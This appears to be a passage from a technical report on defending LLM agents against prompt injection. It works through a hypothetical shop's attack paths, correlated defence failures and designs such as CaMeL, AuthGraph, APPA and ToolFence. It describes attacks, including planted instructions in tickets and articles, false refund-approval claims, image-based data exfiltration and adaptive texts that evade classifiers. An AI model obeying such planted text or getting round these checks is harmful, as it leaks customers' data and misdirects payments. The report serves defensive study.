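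Checking every model before installing it is therefore an incomplete defence, because it does nothing about a rule that a clean agent picks up afterwards.

The mathematics treats the six core conditions alike, but Matsuoka warns that a defender can't enforce them all equally well. Showing that no hidden rule is present, or that nothing will activate it, requires judging the meaning of text or tracing where everything came from, and either method may miss something. Ordinary software can refuse a deletion or keep backups that no agent's credentials can access. These controls work whatever the model has absorbed, as long as every action must pass through them and the agent can't change them. A list of permissions in the model's instructions doesn't meet these requirements, because the compromised model would be interpreting it.

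Even an enforceable cut may not prevent all harm. Good backups remove the sixth condition and so prevent lasting damage across the fleet, which is the harm Matsuoka defined, but they don't prevent the first deletion. An organisation that can't tolerate even a brief loss of data would need to define the harm differently and look for cuts again.

The expressions specify only which conditions must be true together, and Matsuoka states that they are "not probability products". If each of the shipped route's eight conditions had an even chance of being true, multiplying them would give about 0.4%. That figure would have the same faults as ATAG's risk scores, since the available studies aren't comparable and the conditions may not be independent. For example, if one popular add-on carries the rule, protects it from deletion and comes with broad permissions, several of the eight conditions have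 a single cause. Matsuoka found evidence for the separate parts of the attack, but no public record up to 5 August 2026 of anyone completing the whole sequence.

Some conditions are also a matter of degree. "Spread between agents" doesn't mean that one agent can infect another, but that infection can reach enough of them to cause the harm. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two kinds of agent. Each infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones on average, and each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 of its own kind and 0.55 networked ones. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, because each replaces itself with fewer than one new case. Together they can. When both within-group figures are below one, the infection grows if the product of the two cross-group figures exceeds the product of the within-group shortfalls:

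0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.14

A defender can therefore remove the condition by bringing the whole loop below the threshold, without blocking every message. Checking each kind of agent separately would make the system seem safer than it is.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two popular rules for people who build agents depend on claims about necessary conditions, and the shop's paths can test them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and external communication. That is a claim that the three together are sufficient. The advice to remove one of them needs the reverse claim, that theft requires all three:

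theft of data ⇒ private data AND untrusted content AND external communication

If this is right, each of the three properties is a cut set for theft. The warning rests on the premise that models follow instructions in whatever they read, regardless of who wrote it, so a builder has to assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model may control it. The builder also has to recognise every form of each property. This is probably hardest for external communication, which Willison says includes loading an image or just showing the user a link to click.

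The rule works well on P1 and P2 but doesn't help with P3, where the harm is a false refund. The shop would lose the same amount of money even if it hid every other customer's record from the support agent. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) accepts that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties within one session:

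- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. The premise is that the worst results of prompt injection require the full chain from A through B to C. Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents an agent's own mistakes or less serious results, such as false information in an answer.

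Whether the rule covers P3 depends first on what B includes. Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any sensitive system, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment service belongs in B, so P3 involves all three properties. But this reading comes close to making the rule true by definition, because if B covers every system in which an attacker could do serious harm, then serious harm requires B. The builder still has to decide which systems those are, which is the hard part.

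The rule also leaves a gap at P3 if the shop applies it to one agent at a time. Suppose the shop installs b and c. The support agent still reads tickets and customer records but can no longer email data to strangers, so it has A and B. The payments agent has a finance credential and issues refunds, so it has B and C, and it now reads only articles that the shop's staff have approved. If the shop treats the handoff as an internal message, neither agent appears to have all three properties. P3 is still open, however, because the case summary carries the false claim from the support agent to the payments agent. This happens even though the payments agent starts with a fresh context, which the rule would normally count as a new session.

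Meta's underlying idea of breaking the chain from A to C covers this case if the shop follows the chain through both agents. The handoff would then count as untrustworthy input, and the payments agent would need a check. Adding d provides that check and completes the minimal cut set {b, c, d}.

Meta modelled its rule partly on a 2019 rule for the Chromium web browser, which lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*). Chromium's programmers can remove one of these conditions by writing the code in a safe language, but people who build agents have no safe kind of model to switch to.

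### Networks without a shared point

A network may have no point that lies on every route. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies one such case, Unguard, a demonstration network that resembles a social media site and has serious flaws by design. Its attack graph has 33 nodes and 57 edges. An outside attacker can pursue five targets through four largely independent kinds of attack: attacking a Redis data store, using SQL injection against a database, attacking the internet-facing Envoy proxy, and tricking a server into making requests. No node that the defender can protect lies on all the routes. Each kind of attack also has alternative routes, so protecting one node can't fully stop even one kind.

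Some nodes are still more useful to protect than others. The MariaDB database lies on routes that use SQL injection and on routes that use the tricked server, so protecting it interferes with both. Kouam and Rass modelled a defender who checks the network at random times and an attacker who averages two steps between checks. With one well-chosen node protected, the attacker had about a 37.5% chance of reaching a target between checks. With five, the chance fell to 9%. Placing the five protections on the shortest routes instead left it at 27.5%, because the attacker took a parallel route.

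Their graph of the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, has 16 nodes, 24 edges and a much clearer bottleneck. One node lies on every route from the first entry point to three of the four targets. Five well-chosen protections cut the attacker's chance of success to 2.5%. But that node isn't a cut set by itself, because a route from the fourth entry point to the remaining target avoids it.

The figures for both networks assume that a sensor on a protected node never misses an attacker. The Unguard map also came from an AI tool that explored the network, and Kouam and Rass note that different versions of the tool produce different maps. A point that appears to lie on every route may therefore lie only on every route found so far. Unguard isn't an agent system either, but the shop has the same structure on a smaller scale, with useful shared points but none that lies on every route. A defender in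 this position needs a set of controls and should be suspicious of any product sold as a single point that stops every attack.

### When a shared control fails

A drawback of sharing a control is that one failure can open several paths. With {c, e}, only the refund check blocks P3, P4 and P5. If a programmer breaks it during an update, all three open at once, whereas separate controls for each path would fail one at a time.

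The objection is correct, but separate controls have a weakness too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each control has a 5% chance of not working when an attacker arrives, and that they fail independently. With five separate controls, one for each path, the chance that at least one path is open is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With only c and e, the chance that at least one control fails is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. Having fewer controls that can fail is an advantage because the attacker needs only one open path, but each failure opens more paths.

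One way is to cover each path twice, so that at least two of the chosen controls close it. In the shop, only a and c close P1, so the shop needs both. P2 requires b and c, and P5 requires b and e. Together these make {a, b, c, e}, which also covers P3 with a and e, and P4 with b and e. The handoff check isn't needed. The result combines {a, b} and {c, e}, so the shop would have one complete set of controls on what its agents read and another on what they do. If all four fail independently, the chance that any path is open falls from almost 10% to about 1%.

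Matsuoka describes a similar hardened fleet. It combines signed releases, checks on what enters memory, restricted messages between agents, minimal permissions and backups that agents can't alter, so that two or more outside controls cut each route.

How much a second control helps depends on whether it fails at the same times as the first. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections, and they often describe its size with a "beta factor", the share of a control's failures that also affect the other. If each control fails with probability p and the share is β, then roughly

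chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term represents the common cause, and the second represents coincidence. With p at 5%, the chance that a path is open is as follows.

| Controls on the path | Chance that it is open |
|---|---|
| One | 5% |
| Two that fail independently | 0.25% |
| Two with a tenth of their failures in common | About 0.7% |

A common cause behind a tenth of each control's failures almost triples the risk and accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 percentage points. A third control with the same weakness would barely help, because the common cause would keep the total at or above 0.5%.

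The effect is even larger with many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layered safety with an example equivalent to ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If a tenth of each technique's failures are common to all ten, they fail together about 1% of the time, so a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be as reliable as all ten combined.

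Real defences may have more than a tenth of their failures in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven defences around one model, facing an attacker who adapted to them. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. They included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal state. For all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, failures tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. On this scale 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always fail together. For two controls that each fail 5% of the time, a correlation φ gives

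chance that both fail = p² + φp(1 − p),

which is 1.7% at the low end of that range and 3.8% at the high end. At the high end, the second control adds very little. The shop's controls are of different kinds, so these correlations may not apply to them, but they are a reason not to assume independence.

The cause of such correlations is uncertain. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association between layered jailbreak defences to how hard it is to elicit each harmful behaviour from the undefended model. The remainder was no larger than the variation between repeated attacks, and the study didn't settle whether protecting the same model contributes to it. If difficulty is most of the explanation, some requests are easy to get past every defence, even if the filters come from two suppliers.

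The shop can do better by pairing controls that depend on different facts. A cleverly worded ticket might get past the text filter in a, and a second text filter would probably struggle to catch it too. The recipient check in c depends only on whose data is leaving and where it is going. The two controls can also fail differently. A filter may miss one ticket in twenty, in which case an attacker who keeps rewording the ticket has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts, if the attempts are independent. A recipient check is more likely to work every time or, if it is misconfigured, to fail every time. Giving each control a single failure rate, such as 5%, would not show this difference.

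Controls that check different facts can still run on the same software. The shop might well put c and e in one gateway, a program that handles all the agents' outgoing requests, because that is cheaper to build and maintain. A crash, a bad update or a stolen administrator password could then disable both. If they were the shop's only controls, all five paths would open together. Suppose the gateway fails 5% of the time, and c and e fail only when it does. The chance that at least one path is open would be 5%, about half the chance with separate controls, but the chance that every path is open would rise from 0.25% to 5%.

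The double cover {a, b, c, e} withstands this failure because {a, b} still closes every path when c and e are lost. Each path has one control from {a, b} and one from {c, e}, so a common cause is dangerous only if it disables controls from both pairs. If the shop also ran the ticket filter in the gateway, a gateway failure would leave only b, and P1 and P3 would open. Similarly, if one administrator account could both approve articles and edit the refund rules, anyone who stole it could disable b and e, which would open P5.

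## Controls on what the model reads and how data is labelled

On each of the shop's five paths, a model acts on something an attacker wrote. If the support agent and the payments agent run on the same model, that model is the most widely shared point in the system. A defender can make it less likely to act on attackers' text, and one such improvement affects several paths. Because the model will still sometimes obey an attacker, a defender can also limit what the attacker's text can change.

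### Training the model and screening its input

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it many examples in which a document or tool result contains a stray instruction, and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes three methods. StruQ separates instructions from data in a structured input, SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction, and instruction-hierarchy training teaches it to rank instructions by source. All three change how likely the model is to obey an attacker, but none restricts which tools it can call if it does.

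An input classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller, that scores how closely a text resembles an injection before the main model reads it. The harness withholds any text that scores above a threshold. The shop's ticket filter, control a, would probably be such a classifier. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also withholds more tickets from honest customers, who can easily outnumber attackers. Suppose that 10 tickets in 10,000 are malicious, and that the filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The staff would receive about 109 flagged tickets, of which nine would be attacks.

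Both measures target planted instructions, which P1, P2 and P5 depend on. P3 and P4 instead depend on a false claim that a manager has approved a refund, which a model that follows no injected instructions can still treat as true. The claim is also hard for the classifier to detect, because honest customers also write that a manager promised them a refund. The least realistic assumption in the earlier cut-set calculation was that control a would always catch such claims.

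### How often injections succeed

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. According to figures VentureBeat took from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

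If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The lower figure suggests that some attack goals succeed after a few attempts while others keep failing. A defender therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the single-attempt rate, and needs to measure success over repeated attempts.

Later models resist prompt injection much better. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a set of 19 attack scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the results, single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan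 injection benchmark.

Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards against misuse. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card. In February, attacks on the older Opus 4.6 had succeeded 0% of the time in coding. The attacks had probably improved since then, so even one company's figures may not be comparable between cards.

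OpenAI's figures show that its models fail much more often against indirect injection than against direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Its failure rate was therefore more than a hundred times higher for indirect attacks, the kind that starts in the shop's knowledge base on P2, P4 and P5.

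These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both appeared within six weeks of the GPT-6 Sol result. A defender who relies on a model's resistance has to retest it with every upgrade.

### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defences added protective wording to the model's input, some trained the model, and others used classifiers or a hidden test that the attacker supposedly couldn't anticipate. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, tried it, scored the result and revised the text. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

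Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search raised the attack success rate to 96%. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One text that got past a classifier said that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. That reads like an ordinary office rule, and a classifier strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

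Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets, and in the classifier tests the attack program received the classifier's score after each attempt. An attacker writing tickets to the shop would see only a reply. The results therefore indicate what a determined expert can do, and an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. But limiting feedback offers the shop little reassurance. On a selected subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

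Developers have since reported their own tests with adaptive attacks, including the one that produced Fable 5's 0.41%. That figure is far below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025, although the tests differ. Some academic comparisons don't yet account for adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues say that SecAlign, a close relative of MetaSecAlign, lets through only 2% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with planted injections. MetaSecAlign had the same reported rate on that benchmark before the adaptive search defeated it.

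A better-trained model reduces the risk on P1, P2 and P5 together, and the shop can adopt one with little effort because the developer has already done the work. Classifiers are imperfect, but Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers. Both reduce the number of attacks that the shop's other controls must stop, but neither is enough to close a path. That weakens the cut set {a, b}, because a single ticket that gets past a is enough to open P1 or P3.

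### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

Structural separation keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides which tools to call, on the assumption that some injections will work. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed an influential version called CaMeL in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). If a customer asked the shop how to descale a kettle, a system built like CaMeL would work as follows.

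1. A planning model receives a trusted request and a list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a plan: read the ticket, extract the question, search the knowledge base, draft an answer, and email the answer to the customer who filed the ticket.
2. A second model reads the ticket and the article. It has no tools and can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as the question and the answer. If the article contains an instruction to email another customer's record, the instruction may spoil the answer but can't add a step to the plan.
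3. The software that runs the plan attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. An answer based on a supplier's article is labelled as supplier text, and anything copied from a customer's record keeps that record's restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The shop's policy might allow a customer's data to go only to that customer, and a refund to go only to an account number taken from the order record.

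When people give instructions to their own assistants, the planner can work from what they type. But the shop's tickets come from strangers, and a plan based on a malicious ticket could be malicious from the start. The shop would need to use its own written procedure as the trusted request and treat the ticket as data.

With that arrangement, the policy on recipients closes P1 and P2. P3 and P4 need a further rule that a manager's approval counts only if it comes from the shop's staff records. The claim in the ticket would then have the wrong label, and the payments agent's software could reject it. But the label has to be passed on in the handoff, and the shop's case summary is plain English and doesn't record who supplied each claim. On P5, the policy stops the refund from going to a stranger's account, but it can't stop the article from giving false refund terms, because the payments agent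 is supposed to get those terms from the article.

Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks and took nine times as long on each. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed none. They were comparing CaMeL with their own design, so they may not have configured it to perform at its best. Still, some loss is to be expected, because a planner that hasn't read anything can't allow for what the agent will find.

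### IPIGuard and AuthGraph

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, tried to keep the fixed plan while giving the agent some room to adapt. Their planner draws a graph of tool calls, with an arrow from one call to another if the second needs the first's result. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in missing details as results arrive. It may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything.

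This stops an injected instruction from adding a payment, but if the plan already includes one, the attacker only needs to change the recipient. To prevent that, IPIGuard tells the model to put any instruction it finds in the data into a separate tool call, then returns a fake result without running the call. Because the instruction then appears to have been carried out, the model is more likely to fill in the planned payment correctly. This part of the defence is probabilistic because it works only if the model makes the separate call.

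When An and colleagues removed the freedom to read more but left the decoy in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 69% to 52%. But they treat read-only calls as safe, including visits to a website that an attacker has named. This is risky, as in EchoLeak, where Copilot's answer leaked data when the employee's browser loaded an image. A tool that can fetch any address can send information out in the address itself, so the shop would have to classify it as a tool that acts.

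In the shop, IPIGuard would block an extra email on P1 and P2, though an attacker might still alter the reply the agent had planned to send. It misses P3 and P4 if the plan already includes the handoff and the refund, because the false claim doesn't need to add a call. On P5 the plan already includes a refund, so the shop would rely on the decoy.

AuthGraph, designed by Wang and colleagues, checks where each detail of a tool call came from by comparing two graphs. A planner makes the first, the authorised graph, from the user's request and the list of tools, without seeing any outside text. This graph lists the calls the planner expects and the permitted sources for each sensitive detail. The second graph records what the agent did, including anything it did under an attacker's influence.

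In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has planted a line in a hotel listing that recommends the flight code EVIL-123. The agent calls the correct booking tool with this plausible-looking code, so the call would pass a check on the tool's name. But AuthGraph blocks the booking because the authorised graph requires the code to come from the flight search, and EVIL-123 appears only in the hotel results.

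AuthGraph uses three checks. Ordinary software blocks unauthorised calls once the plan is complete, a language model judges unexpected calls made earlier, and text matching and model judgement are used together to verify the source of each detail. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the three checks together let 1% of attacks through. Removing any one of them raised the share to between 12% and 21%.

The table compares the three designs on AgentDojo using GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model. The IPIGuard figures come from An and colleagues, who averaged over four kinds of attack. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues.

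| Design | Attacks that succeed, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 17%, 0% | 73%, 48% |
| IPIGuard | 13%, 0.7% | 68%, 67% |
| AuthGraph | 17%, 1% | 73%, 69% |

AuthGraph lowers task completion more on AgentDyn, where GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 50% to 37%, though GPT-4o's fell only from 53% to 51%. Wang and colleagues also excluded two successful attacks, out of 60 samples, in which the user had told the agent to act on a document that turned out to be poisoned. They argue that the user had authorised the result. The shop can't dismiss such cases, because its agents' whole job is to act on what customers and suppliers write.

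On P1 and P2, AuthGraph would block an email whose recipient came from a ticket or an article, if the planner had named the customer's account as the only permitted source. It doesn't cover P3 and P4, because Wang and colleagues designed it for a single agent and it can't follow a claim through a handoff. On P5, it could catch a changed account number but would miss a false refund percentage, because it can't detect poisoned content in the source the planner has approved.

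These percentages are also a poor guide to how much the designs would add to a current model. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left AgentDojo out of their tests in *APPA* because leading models now resist its standard attacks completely, even without a defence. The structural argument is stronger evidence than the percentages, because if the software won't run tools outside the plan, no wording in an article can make it do so. The parts that depend on a model's judgement, such as IPIGuard's decoy and AuthGraph's check on unexpected calls, still need tests against adaptive attackers.

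### Recovering from labels that are too strict

Labels can make an agent useless in a different way. Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is how far the system trusts it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

When two pieces of data are combined, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Suppose a reply uses Ana's order record, which is trusted but which only Ana and the staff may read, and a help article that anyone may read but nobody has vetted. The reply may go only to Ana and the staff, and its trust level is low.

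The agent's label combines the labels of everything it has read by intersecting their permitted readers and taking the lowest trust level, so each new item either leaves the label unchanged or tightens it. One unvetted article can therefore bar the agent from every action that requires trusted data until the task ends, even if the agent later reads something trustworthy.

Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, gives the agent permitted ways to continue after a refusal. Depending on the reason for the refusal, the agent can complete a missing earlier step, obtain approval for that exact call, or pass the data through an approved process, such as one that removes personal details. An attacker can't reuse the approval for another call.

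The agent can also read untrusted text in a temporary branch, which is a copy of itself with its own label. Before the branch starts reading, the original agent sets a fixed form for the answer. The form may contain items such as yes-or-no answers, whole numbers within a range and choices from a list, but no free text. The branch reads the text and fills in the form, and the harness discards everything else the branch writes.

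The shop's payments agent could use a branch to read refund terms. Its form would have one field for whether the product is refundable and another for the percentage of the price due, from 0 to 100. It has no field for an account number, so a poisoned article can't redirect the money on P5. The article could still cause the branch to report 100% for a product that isn't refundable. Kravchenko and colleagues state that the form restricts the format of an answer but can't establish that it is true, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer.

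A similar form would improve the handoff. If the support agent could send only an order number and a reason chosen from a list, it could not pass on the claim about a manager's approval. This narrows P3 and P4, but a customer could still lie about the reason. APPA's reader sets are the main control on P1 and P2 because they keep a customer's record from going to anyone outside its set R.

A check before a tool call also needs to account for the data the tool will read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check on the agent's current label L would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA combines L with d, the label the operator has declared for the tool's data, and checks L ∧ d before the tool runs. It therefore refuses the call if the recipient isn't entitled to see the ledger.

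Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks. In half of the runs, they also encouraged the models to follow instructions embedded in data, so the results didn't depend only on the models' own resistance. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. On the public benchmark, 40–69% of attacks succeeded against unguarded agents given the same encouragement. Agents with APPA completed 64–77% of tasks on that benchmark and 87–91% on a set of office workflows.

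The recovery options account for much of that usefulness. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested remedies cut completion of the office workflows to 35%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, which suggests that the labels and checks provided the security. The evidence is limited because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the office workflows themselves, and the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs. APPA also depends on accurate declarations, so if the shop labelled suppliers' articles as trusted, the checks would let them through.

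### Retrieval permissions and control of writes

Some information never needs to reach the model. When a user asks a question, the harness can search only the documents that this user may read:

searchable(u) = {d : u ∈ R(d)},

where u is the user and R(d) is the set of people who may read document d. The filter has to run before the text enters the model's input. After that, an instruction not to reveal a document is only a request to the model, and an output filter has to recognise the secret however the model words it.

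The shop could apply the same rule to customer records, so that the support agent can open only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling. The filter must identify that customer from the account that filed the ticket and ignore any name in the text. This closes P1, because the attacker's ticket gives access only to the attacker's own record. It narrows P2 but doesn't close it, because when an innocent customer asks about a kettle, the poisoned article can still cause the agent to email that customer's record to a stranger. The filter has no effect on P3, P4 or P5, which don't require anyone else's record.

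Read permissions also don't keep poisoned text out, since an attacker has no reason to restrict who can read it. Keeping it out requires control over who may write. The shop's control b, staff approval of edits to the knowledge base, covers P2, P4 and P5 but misses P1 and P3, which start in tickets. For b to work, the shop has to show reviewers exactly the text the model will receive, including anything a web page would hide. Each approval should also apply to only one version of an article, or a supplier could get a harmless article approved and change it the next day. Even then, a reviewer who doesn't know a product's real refund terms could easily approve false ones, so b won't always block P5.

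Memory is harder to protect because the agent writes to it. If an agent summarises a malicious ticket and saves the summary, a later task may trust the attacker's text as the agent's own note unless the memory keeps the ticket's original label. The shop's agents currently have no such memory. If the shop added one to record customers' preferences, an attacker could plant a note that a manager always approves their refunds, and P3 would then work through later tickets that contained no false claim. The shop could reduce this risk by limiting which steps may save notes, storing each note with its label, and reapplying the label whenever an agent reads the note.

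Those checks can block a lot of legitimate work. In Kravchenko and colleagues' ordinary runs, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory tasks. FIDES, an earlier labelling system, completed all 150 in a configuration that did not check the route from memory to the user. When the researchers encouraged the models to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that FIDES configuration and none against APPA.

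## Checks on every tool call and outgoing message

Labels such as APPA's have an effect only if software checks them before the agent acts. This software, called a tool-call gate, inspects each call the model requests and either lets the harness run it or refuses it. All five of the shop's paths end in an email or a refund, so a gate on those two functions is on every path. Controls c and e are rules for such a gate.

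A check doesn't help if an attacker can bypass it, so it needs complete mediation. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a page of extracts from a classic work on computer protection, defines this as follows: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every action of a given kind passes the check, whichever tool, program or other agent starts it.

### The argument for a gate

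The case for relying on a gate has four premises:

1. An attacker can't do harm unless the agent takes an action.
2. Every action an agent takes is a tool call.
3. Every tool call passes the gate.
4. The gate can distinguish permitted calls from harmful ones.

If all four hold, an attack fails whatever text has reached the model. None of them holds without exception, though.

An agent can cause harm through its words alone. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on DTap, a collection of simulated attacks on agents in fields such as customer service, travel and medicine. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay entirely in the agent's reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without the gate and 30.2% with it. Across all the tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate, but the gate had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. Instead, agents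 misreported bills or asked customers for passport or card details under a false pretext. The shop's agent replies by email, so its replies do go through the gate, but a rule about recipients can't establish that a reply is true.

Some actions happen after the tool call or outside it. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser, not the agent, sent out the stolen data. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect that appeared about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no matching event in the monitoring records.

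Shell access, which lets an agent run any program on a computer, is the most obvious way around a gate. The gate can inspect the command but not everything the program will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but would also run any code hidden in the script. If that code contacted the payment service directly, the agent would never call the refund function, and a gate on that function would have nothing to check. Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses any call whose effect it can't determine. Shell commands made up 2,728 of those 5,792 refusals, so this policy is safe but hinders agents that do a lot of their work in a shell.

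Some harnesses may also not allow the gate to block calls. Zhang and colleagues could block calls in DeepSeek Harness, but the connection they tested in OpenCode only let them record what happened. Those records are useful for an investigation, but recording alone doesn't block any attack path.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the gate can recognise a harmful call, because an attacker can put a malicious value into a permitted call or combine several permitted calls into a harmful sequence.

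### Default-deny policies

A default-deny gate refuses every call unless a rule permits it. If somebody forgets to write a rule for a tool, the tool doesn't work and a user complains, whereas a tool missing from a list of forbidden calls remains available to attackers and nobody may notice.

Specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treat default deny at the tool call as the most critical design pattern for agent security, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial control of this kind, which runs outside the agent's code and uses rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS notes that it covers the tool traffic routed through it, so complete mediation still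 depends on closing every other connection.

An example in AWS documentation, written to explain the policy language, permits a user called "refund-agent" to issue refunds of less than $500. The rule checks the caller's identity and the refund amount, but not whether the shop owes the refund. On P3, P4 and P5 the payments agent itself makes the call, so the rule would allow a false refund of $499, even if it were repeated ten times.

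In June 2026, AWS added screening for prompt injection and sensitive data to the same gateway (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*). This is convenient, but it means the two controls can fail from the same cause.

### ToolFence and hostile arguments

ToolFence, the design of Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, is a gate that checks the values inside each call. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate language model receives the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. It writes a list of permissions for the task. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, a maximum number of uses and a condition on each argument. There are three kinds of condition:

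- The argument must equal a value in the user's request or a trusted record.
- It must come from a named field in the output of a named tool.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it has no bearing on security.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The permission covers one payment of that amount to that recipient. An injected instruction then leads the agent to request a $100 payment to Mallory. A simple list of allowed tools would let this payment through, but ToolFence refuses it because the recipient doesn't match. Ordinary software makes this comparison. It also reserves the single permitted use before the payment runs, so the agent can't send the same payment twice. Text in a tool's output can't create a permission, though it can supply a value where a permission calls for one.

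The first list of permissions often omits a step the task turns out to need. When the agent requests such a step, a second isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies it. If so, ToolFence adds a narrow permission and the agent tries again.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with several models. These are the results for Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeed, without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
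|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Content the agent reads | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| ASB | Content and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records, over a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

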